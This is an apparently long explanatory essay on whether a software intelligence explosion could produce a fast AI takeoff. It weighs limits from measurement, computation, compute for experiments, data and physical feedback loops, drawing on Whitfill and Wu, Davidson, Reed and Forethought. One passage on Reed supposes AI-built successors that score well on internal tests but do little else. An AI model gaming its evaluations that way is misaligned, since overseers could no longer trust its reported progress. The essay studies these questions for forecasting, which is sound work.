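Filming two apples would not help much. They fall side by side, not towards each other, and the gravitational pull between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal also shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, asks how anyone could derive general relativity from them, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

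titotal is arguing against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. He takes the passage to mean that the AI would consider Newton's law very likely and general relativity fairly likely, whereas Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration. The weaker claim may be true, but it is much less useful to a defender of fast takeoff. An AI can't safely build anything on a theory that is merely one of the many it is considering.

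The underlying limit holds for any mind. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, can be written as:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long anyone thinks. A reasoner can still prefer the simpler theory, which often works, but that preference was already part of the old odds.

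Physicists working on quantum gravity, the attempt to unite general relativity with quantum theory, already have several sophisticated candidate theories, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity. According to Science 2.0, they lack experiments that would let them choose one. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran added a proposal developed with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the proposal reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and that physicists' reactions have been mixed. Any successful theory of quantum gravity has to reproduce those equations, so this result can't show that the proposal is right. AI can apparently produce more candidates quickly, but having more of them doesn't help physicists choose between them.

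### Unmeasured quantities and chaos

Knowing the right theory also isn't enough to predict how a particular object will behave. Suppose someone hands an AI a block of silicon and asks about its electrical properties. These depend on impurities, so the AI needs to know which ones the block contains. If nobody has measured them and nothing in its data is correlated with them, it can't work them out. Yudkowsky agrees that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He would add that correlations are everywhere, and that a superintelligence might infer a lot from the supplier's name or the price. That would narrow down the possibilities, but an accurate answer might still require a measurement.

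In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times more precisely by about 40. Better reasoning would make the best use of the measurements, but it could not make up for the precision the instruments lacked.

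An AI can often get around both limits by choosing what to work on. It could make its own silicon to a known purity instead of analysing an unknown block. It could design machines that aren't sensitive to small errors, or that measure and correct them as they run, as an autopilot does. Human engineers do this too, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it. This helps much less with things the AI did not design, such as living bodies, the weather or an economy.

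### When the calculation takes too long

Even if an AI knows the relevant laws and has all the measurements, it may not be able to calculate the result in time. titotal's field has many such cases. One is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which helps determine properties such as the colour of an LED. In principle, physicists can calculate the band gap of a pure crystal without any experiment, using the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics.

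In practice, solving the equation exactly takes far too much computation. Even with space divided into only ten points in each direction, describing N electrons takes about 10^(3N) numbers, because the equation has to cover every combination of their positions. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so it would take about 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

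Physicists therefore use approximations. The cost of a common fast one grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of a more accurate one, called GW, grows with the fourth power. If the fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, the times increase as follows:

| Electrons | Fast method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
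| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The fast method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two, and even GW has been off by around 10% for some very simple crystals. With GW, a computer 10,000 times as fast can handle only ten times as many electrons in the same time.

Rough simulations can still replace many experiments. If researchers have 10,000 candidate materials and two rounds of simulation each discard 90%, they only have to make and measure the remaining 100 in the laboratory. This works even if the simulations are inexact, as long as they rarely discard the best candidates.

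A superintelligence might find much better approximations. Protein folding once looked like a similar problem because simulating every atom was far too slow. AlphaFold largely avoided the simulation by learning from measured structures. A problem can also be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter, and quantum computers may eventually handle some calculations that ordinary ones can't. But a learned approximation needs accurate examples. If the examples come from an approximate simulation, the learned approximation will tend to reproduce the simulation's errors.

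The requirements in the table therefore reflect the limits of present methods, not of intelligence itself. Each problem presumably also has a minimum requirement that no method can get below, but for most problems nobody knows what it is. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could replace laboratory experiments with simulation, or that it never could.

### What this implies for research on AI itself

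AI research is unusual because several of these limits hardly apply to it. An AI studying its own software can read all the code and inspect every number in the model, so few relevant quantities are hidden from it. An experiment on a small model is also an experiment on a real AI system, much as a simulated chess game is a real chess game, though the result may not carry over to larger models.

The amount of calculation required does limit how far reasoning can replace experiments. Someone can know exactly how a training run works without knowing how good the resulting model will be, just as someone can know the Schrödinger equation without knowing a material's band gap. At present, researchers mostly find out by training the model. A superintelligence might have a theory of learning good enough to predict the result without training, and an AGI that found such a theory early could avoid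 most of its experiments. No known law rules this out. But a defender of a one-day takeoff has to assume either that the AGI finds the theory within that day, before it is superintelligent, or that it has enough time and compute to run the experiments.

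## Whether computing power for experiments limits AI research

An AGI that can't predict the result of a training run has to do the run to find out, and that takes chips. Human researchers are in the same position. Most of their ideas fail, they usually can't tell in advance which ones will, and some ideas that work in a small model don't work in a large one.

AI companies therefore spend far more on trying things out than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales,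 generating training data, models that were never released, and what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

Automated researchers would have to share the chips available for experiments. A company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments has 100 chips per researcher. If AIs bring the number of researchers to a million, each gets a tenth of a chip, or one chip for 2.4 hours a day. The AIs also need chips to run on, which may leave fewer for experiments. How much faster a million researchers would progress than a thousand depends on how well careful thought can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

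### The production function

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and Y the research effort they produce together:

Y = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily compute and labour can replace each other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), and when σ is 0, output is proportional to whichever input is scarcer.

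The table shows what happens to research effort if both inputs start at 1, the weights are equal, compute stays fixed and labour grows.

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | 250,000 times | no limit |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
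| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

With equal weights, the ceiling for σ below 1 is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). It rises steeply as σ approaches 1, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 matters much more than the difference between 0 and 0.5.

If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, making a year's progress in a day requires 365 times today's effort. On a fixed stock of chips, no amount of labour could achieve that unless σ were at least about 0.89. At σ = 1, it would take 133,000 times as much labour. More efficient software could ease this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

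### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from what companies bought. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They assumed that companies get their research done as cheaply as possible. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, such a company buys more compute per employee, and the size of the change reveals σ:

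ln(K / L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), meaning that when the price of compute fell by 1% relative to wages, companies had about 2.6% more research compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a thousandfold increase in labour would make research much faster.

Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for the possibility that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. As those runs grow, the same amount of compute is enough for fewer such experiments. They therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number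 of near-frontier experiments also grows.

The same purchases can produce such different results because the two models use different prices. If the price of compute halves, wages stay the same and a company quadruples its compute per employee, then σ is 2 in the first model.

Now suppose that the company's largest training run also became eight times as big. A near-frontier experiment then needs eight times as much compute and costs four times as much as before, and the company can run only half as many per employee, so σ is 0.5 in the second model. The company spent more on these experiments even though each had become much more expensive, which suggests that it had no good substitute for them.

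### What each estimate implies for an explosion

To connect σ to an intelligence explosion, Whitfill and Wu put the production function into the law of motion for software quality A:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here F, the output of the production function, takes the place of E. Once AI does the research, L grows in proportion to A, but K stays fixed. Whether growth can then accelerate without limit depends on σ:

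| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| below 1 | φ > 1 |

If φ is below 1, the first condition is the same as r > 1. Compute then makes no difference to whether an explosion happens. The last condition is much harder to meet because it requires each percentage gain to make the next one easier. If that were so, a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

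In the middle case, effort has no ceiling, but an explosion still requires (1 − γ) · r > 1. If compute and labour have equal weights, r must be above 2. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute at about two thirds, based on their estimate of its share of research spending, which means r must be above 3. Their central estimates of r are all below 2, so software progress would eventually slow down even though more labour always helped.

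All three conditions are about growth that accelerates forever. A σ slightly below 1 rules that out but still allows a large acceleration before research effort reaches its ceiling. If a takeoff only has to reach superintelligence, how high the ceiling is may matter more than whether there is one.

### The assumed ratio of research to training compute

Whitfill and Wu had to guess much of their data. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The figures for research compute are the weakest. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to all four companies in every year.

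Assuming a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute particularly weakens the pessimistic estimate, because the number of near-frontier experiments depends on that ratio and is therefore constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.

Another problem is that the second model uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, when its figures for research compute are just training compute divided by three. If headcounts had never changed, the calculation would have given a σ of exactly zero, however much compute the companies had really used for experiments. Headcounts did change, so the result contains some information about how companies hired, but none about how they divided their compute between research and training.

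Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that one third was far too low. In OpenAI's 2024 budget, everything other than final training runs cost more than nine times as much as those runs. Being wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't bias σ, but it could be biased if the true ratio changed over time. The new figures cover only 2024 and 2025, so they can't show whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu's preferred way to choose between the models has the same problem. They argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks because they derived their research compute figures from the same training compute that they added.

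They also repeated the estimates with different data and methods. The second σ was always close to or below zero. The first was usually between 1.5 and 2.8, but a different calculation of compute prices lowered it to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. With equal weights, the ceiling would then be about 325 times the starting effort.

Given these problems, the study's numbers are less useful than its finding that the answer depends on whether research needs experiments that grow along with the largest models. It provides little evidence on whether research does need them.

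### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, who worked with Eth on the case for a software intelligence explosion, answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts with estimates from other parts of the economy, such as American manufacturing, where σ for labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, and the two inputs had equal weights, even unlimited superintelligent labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. The full range of estimates he considers gives ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

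Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because AI researchers with plenty of time to think could get much more from the same chips. They could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scales, stop each one as soon as the result was clear, and rewrite the code so that every run used less compute.

These savings multiply. If better choices made half of all experiments unnecessary, early stopping halved the length of the others, and better code halved the computing power needed for each remaining hour, the same chips would do eight times as much useful research. Running the experiments at a tenth of the scale would raise this to 80 times. These numbers are only illustrative, and the savings might overlap in practice. For instance, an AI that chose its experiments well might have fewer hopeless ones to stop early.

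Better code has produced real savings. For example, Whitfill and Wu report that DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%, which is far less than a halving.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research done by AGIs. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers' quality matters even when compute is scarce.

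Chan and colleagues note that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers, or if they worked ten times more slowly, so labour clearly matters today. But this doesn't show that more labour would help as much, because the gains from adding it may have a low ceiling. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort to 18% of its original level, while increasing labour tenfold raises effort by only 82%.

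Davidson's most important reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any value of σ. The condition for an explosion would then be r > 1 again, and a low σ would no longer prevent one.

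This works only if experiments can keep using models of the same ability. If companies use the more efficient software to train more capable models, and experiments have to keep up with those models, the gains cancel out. Doubling the software's efficiency would let a company run twice as many experiments, but each one would have to be equivalent to a run twice as large.

Davidson's Forethought note gives two reasons why computing power for experiments may not limit AI research. First, researchers may be able to learn from experiments that are smaller and smaller compared with the largest models. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen a lot, which should have slowed progress if progress depended on that number.

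The second answer is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which σ is zero and the required size of an experiment never falls relative to the largest run. But researchers became more numerous and more skilled over the same period, which may have hidden some of the effect. Ho and Whitfill also consider the evidence for a steady rate of software progress quite weak, so a moderate slowdown might have gone unnoticed.

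Davidson adds that developers need only one route to superintelligence that isn't limited by compute, and that better scaffolding or better data might be enough. He also draws on the economist Chad Jones's suggestion that inputs become easier to substitute once producers have had time to reorganise. For example, a factory that can't use extra workers this year may be able to use them after changing its methods. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AGIs might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. If so, compute might not hold back a takeoff of several months, but in a one-day takeoff the reorganisation alone could take the whole day.

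His best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He thinks this would hardly affect the early stages of an explosion, but under the formula, the effect becomes noticeable quite soon. With a thousand times as much labour, effort rises about 32-fold at σ = 1 and only about tenfold at σ = 0.83. With 100,000 times as much labour, it rises 316-fold at σ = 1 and 20-fold at σ = 0.83.

Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute limits. He defines an explosion as software gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year, without additional hardware. So although he largely rejects the compute objection, he thinks software alone probably wouldn't produce this much progress in a year.

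### Learning from smaller runs

Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model already contains the quantity that could overturn it. They write the number of near-frontier experiments as:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Here x is the gain from extrapolation. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest run is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000, and a company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, and a fixed x, however large, changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion.

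But if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, x rises, and the same chips can run more useful experiments. In the worst case, where σ is zero, a thousand times as much labour doesn't increase research effort by itself, but together with a thousandfold increase in x it makes research effort 1,000 times as large.

If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if x grows by a factor of at least 2^(1/r) each time software efficiency doubles. At Chan and colleagues' average r of 1.39, x must grow by at least 65% or so per doubling. Once software was 370 times as efficient, researchers would have to learn as much as before from experiments about 70 times smaller relative to the largest run.

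Researchers have already made progress of this kind. They train a series of small models, plot each model's error against its training compute, and extend the curve to larger models. Chan and colleagues note that this extrapolation works from very small scales for some questions, and think further research could plausibly improve it.

A series of tests at different scales is better than a single test. Suppose an old training method starts with an error of 1, which falls by 20% each time compute grows tenfold. A new method starts worse, at 1.2, but its error falls by 25% each time. With 100 times the starting compute, the old method is still ahead, at 0.64 against 0.675. With 1,000 times, the new one is ahead, at 0.506 against 0.512, and its relative lead keeps growing. Researchers who compared the methods only at the smallest scale would discard the better one. By testing at three small scales,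 they could see which error falls faster and predict the crossover without training a large model.

The prediction fails if the trend changes at a scale nobody has tested. A method may become unstable in very large models, or an ability may be absent from all the small ones, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. As AI improves, the gap in scale between the largest runs and the small tests also grows, so researchers may need better extrapolation just to keep x the same.

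Smaller experiments also finish sooner. An experiment that used a thousandth of the computation of a three-month training run would take about two hours on the same chips, if it ran equally efficiently, so an AI could run about eleven in a row in a day. If a one-day takeoff depended on the findings, the AI would have to extrapolate from them reliably enough to skip the full-size run that would normally confirm them.

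### Studies that could settle the question

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that analyzing more statistics on past spending would add little, and propose several experiments. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each discovers. Because the budgets would be random, the result wouldn't depend on why some companies buy more chips than others. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found almost as many improvements, compute would be a weak bottleneck.

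A second experiment would test algorithms that work in small training runs in successively larger ones, to measure how reliably researchers can extrapolate. A third would separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, because an explosion is less likely if most software progress has come from data. Ho and Whitfill would also look at whether past advances came mainly from companies with a lot of compute or from the same few people wherever they worked.

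Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ. In the meantime, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Those figures would at least replace the assumed ratio of one third.

Two studies from 2026 test part of what Davidson claimed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. The AI under test described each experiment, and a second AI, the same in every trial, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt at one of the eight research tasks, such as selecting training data, could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human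 attempt at each task served as the standard.

The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach the same score, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final scores, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

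This is direct evidence that better choices can replace some compute. The saving so far is about twofold, and a thousandfold saving would take almost nine more doublings. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback and clear scores, which much of AI research doesn't give. And since every experiment had to fit on one chip, the study can't show whether the systems would be equally good at predicting what works in a very large model.

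The saving is in *serial* compute, the hours spent running experiments one after another on the same chip. Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours of computation for work that takes an expert 40.

The other study, *PrimeScientist* (2026), tested an AI research system that spends part of its budget on planning which directions to pursue. Across six tasks, it made 29% fewer research attempts than a system called AutoResearch (112 against 158), but its results were comparable or better. Both systems had the same budget for running the AI, so the number of attempts fell partly because planning used some of that budget.

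Neither study measures σ, because neither varies labour and compute separately. A researcher could do that on a small scale by giving one, ten or a hundred copies of an AI the same task and randomly varying the number of chips they share. The result would show how soon extra copies stop helping when compute is scarce, but not whether the copies' discoveries work at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing this requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

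## Learning about the world outside software

AI research is unusually convenient for an AI company to automate, because the company can observe its own researchers, run the experiments on its own computers and score many of the results automatically. An AI that became far better than humans at AI research would not necessarily be better than them at biology, engineering or politics, where results arrive slowly and are often hard to interpret. This affects how long takeoff would last, because a superintelligence must be far better than the best humans in nearly all fields.

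### Reed's argument from practice

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce superhuman skill at other things. Reed used to work at GovAI, a research institute for AI policy. His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
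3. Learning more from each piece of data wouldn't solve this, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply it either.
5. So outside coding, AI will become superintelligent only by working in the real economy, which takes time.

Present AI's abilities are uneven, which is some evidence that skill depends on practice. Reed notes that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. AI companies also pay for practice environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. According to Mechanize, a company that builds them, an engineer spends about a week on each one to correct a single failing in a leading model. If skills carried over easily between tasks, companies would have less reason to buy environments this narrow.

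Reed thinks that for most tasks the companies have plenty of text about the task but no record of anyone doing it. A biography of a president, for example, is not a record of how to become one. He compares training on this kind of text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also finds that Anthropic's model Claude writes good strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Programming is an exception because the code is the finished work.

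The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI confined to a data centre would have to judge its successors by their scores on internal tests, and might produce systems that score well and do little else. Reed points out that on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Programming is easier to grade than most work, so a test of political skill would probably be much less reliable.

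His more speculative reason for distrusting simulations comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that some information exists only after people have acted. Nobody, including the buyers, knows how many people will buy a new product until it goes on sale. An AI could make a good guess, but it would have to sell the product to find out.

Reed is right that better learning is useless where there is no data, but few subjects have none. Medical students learn a lot from textbooks before they treat anyone. Reading greatly reduces the practice they need afterwards, though it isn't enough to make them surgeons.

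### Forethought's reply

Reed's evidence comes from AI systems that learn much less efficiently than people do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that an AI that had mastered AI research could design a better way of learning. The paper distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can train a network to play either. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Like Byrnes, Forethought points to the human brain, which evolved for life on the savannah but can learn string theory.

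After a software intelligence explosion, an AI might know little about surgery but be able to learn it from as few examples as a person needs. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares a teenager, who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more. Collecting enough data looks manageable for an AI that learns efficiently. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, an AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job within four months. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

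Forethought is most uncertain about whether companies would share their data, since a company's advantage over its competitors often comes from what its staff know. An AI developer could pay more for the data than the company expected to earn from it, or promise that the resulting AI would work only for that company. Some owners might still refuse, and employees might resist helping to replace themselves.

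Reed asks how researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. Forethought replies that they could develop the algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. For example, they could develop it on coding and mathematics, then test it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and an old government computer system, followed by a few physical tasks. This is a sensible test, but the comparison with the brain supports it less well than Forethought suggests, because evolution tested brains in the physical world from the start. The brain shows that a way of learning can carry over from physical tasks such as hunting to mathematics, whereas Forethought's argument requires it to carry over from digital tasks to physical ones.

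Forethought also accepts that a shortage of data would slow the software explosion itself. Current models understand the transformer because humans have written millions of articles and programs that explain or use it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so the next models may be worse at working with it than with the transformer. Once models surpass human experts, developers can also no longer improve them by collecting better human examples. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

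In Transformer, Reed gives a less optimistic estimate for one industry. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, he suspects that the AI would first need months of recordings and that its first attempt would fail. He suspects such frictions would add several years to a takeoff. Forethought and Reed disagree about whether learning the world's work would take about one year or several, but neither expects it to take days.

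### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the missing ability is continual learning, which means learning from experience after training has ended. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compares today's models to a series of saxophone students. Each student makes one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions based on what went wrong for the next student, who has to play without practice. No student will learn to play just by reading the instructions, however good they become.

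In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the difficulty, which is that nobody can build a training programme for every judgement of this kind. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and a job includes a hundred such judgements a day.

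If AIs could learn on the job, Patel expects what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one AI would do different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect learn every job in the world. It might become superintelligent quite rapidly without any better algorithm. But in December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning could be five to ten years away, and he expected it to arrive gradually. He also expects diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to notice much that the others missed.

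Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could invent that ability. This objection is weak because AlphaZero plays chess far better than the people who built it, and an AI might likewise build a better learner than itself.

A million copies would gather more than 2,700 years of experience in one working day, but each would have seen only one day of its job. Copies working as surgeons would have watched many operations without knowing which patients recovered, and copies running companies would have made many decisions without seeing a quarter's results. Forethought's recordings would have the same limitation. More than 100,000 people per job could record 300 years' worth of work in a day, but the recordings wouldn't capture anything that takes longer than a day to happen. Old records, such as hospital data on what happened to past patients,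 could fill some of the gap, but they can't show the outcome of a treatment nobody has tried.

Companies also take time to release their models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* points out that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. An AI that learns mainly from its users would miss four months of experience in that time, so developers would be under pressure to release their best models sooner.

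### Three feedback loops

Takeoff might also depend on the physical world because AI runs on chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops through which AI could help produce better AI. The table gives the main delay in each loop. The last column is their rough estimate of the chance that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated that loop and any listed above it, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

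| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and other software | About three months to train a new leading model, much less for post-training | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | 75% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 90% |

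Because of these delays, Davidson and colleagues think AI is unlikely to replace humans extremely suddenly as the main source of AI progress. They add that AI might shorten the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build factories.

No new factory could be built in time to contribute to a takeoff measured in days, so the chip production loop is irrelevant to one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, built in ten months, as an example of extremely fast construction. The chip technology loop is also too slow. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many AI chips as already exist takes about 12 months. At that rate, a day's production adds about 0.2% to the stock. Even if AI made factories ten times as productive overnight, the stock would grow by only about 2% on the first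 day.

That leaves software, and whether it would be enough depends on how far AGI is from superintelligence. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could increase "effective compute" by a factor of about 10^13 before it reached physical limits. A company could then do as much with its existing chips as it could have done with 10^13 times as many chips running the old software. They equate this to about four improvements as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if recent trends continue. Better chip technology might add two more. If superintelligence is four such steps beyond AGI, software could cover the whole distance in principle. If it is six steps beyond, reaching it would also require new chips, which makes a one-day takeoff impossible however quickly the software improves.

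Chip research would also be harder to automate than AI research. Experienced engineers at other companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and pass it on to their apprentices, and the experiments use physical equipment. An AI that had just mastered software would therefore still have to learn this field the way Reed describes.

### Which tests can go faster

Many experiments take longer than they physically need to. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, on a budget of about $3 billion. It finished in April 2003, more than two years early, and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The laboratories spent years on maps, methods and machines, then raised the share of the genome covered from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months, ending in 2000. A private competitor, Celera, did its own sequencing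 in nine months.

Laboratories can now read a person's genome in about a day for less than $1,000, partly because they can compare it with the finished reference genome. So nothing about DNA itself required the Human Genome Project to take 13 years. A superintelligence with the machines of 1990 could have organised the work better, but to finish in a day it would first have had to invent and build a very large number of better machines. More effort also didn't finish the last 8% or so of the genome, which consisted largely of repetitive stretches that the machines of 2003 couldn't read reliably. Researchers completed it only in 2022, with newer machines.

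Rules cause other delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the American drug regulator, the FDA, held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason was a requirement to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI developer couldn't abolish that rule, though a government could do so in an afternoon. Even an unnecessary rule is therefore an obstacle to a one-day takeoff if some essential step depends on it.

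Other tests take as long as the process they measure. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in number in less than ten minutes, so an experiment could cover more than a hundred generations in a day. Fruit flies need over a week for one generation, and human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless some early sign predicts the result. According to Transformer, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

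*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a simple model of how such waiting could limit technology as a whole. In this model, researchers do first whatever they can do in parallel, so extra researchers become less and less useful:

rate of progress = θ · ln S

Here S is research effort and θ is a constant. In the model, 1% more effort currently makes progress about 0.75% faster. Ten million times as much effort makes it only about 13 times as fast, though the exact figure depends on the chosen formula. At that speed, a century's worth of technology would arrive in under eight years, but a single day would bring only about two weeks' worth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, because fields such as mathematics hardly need physical experiments and because AIs could plan the remaining experiments extremely carefully.

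### AI in the laboratory

AI systems have begun to direct physical experiments, which gives some idea of how much time they can save. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make protein production cheaper. The companies used cell-free synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery of cells but without living cells. In each round, GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 interpreted the results to plan the next round. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell 40% below the best earlier result and the yield per litre rose by 27%.

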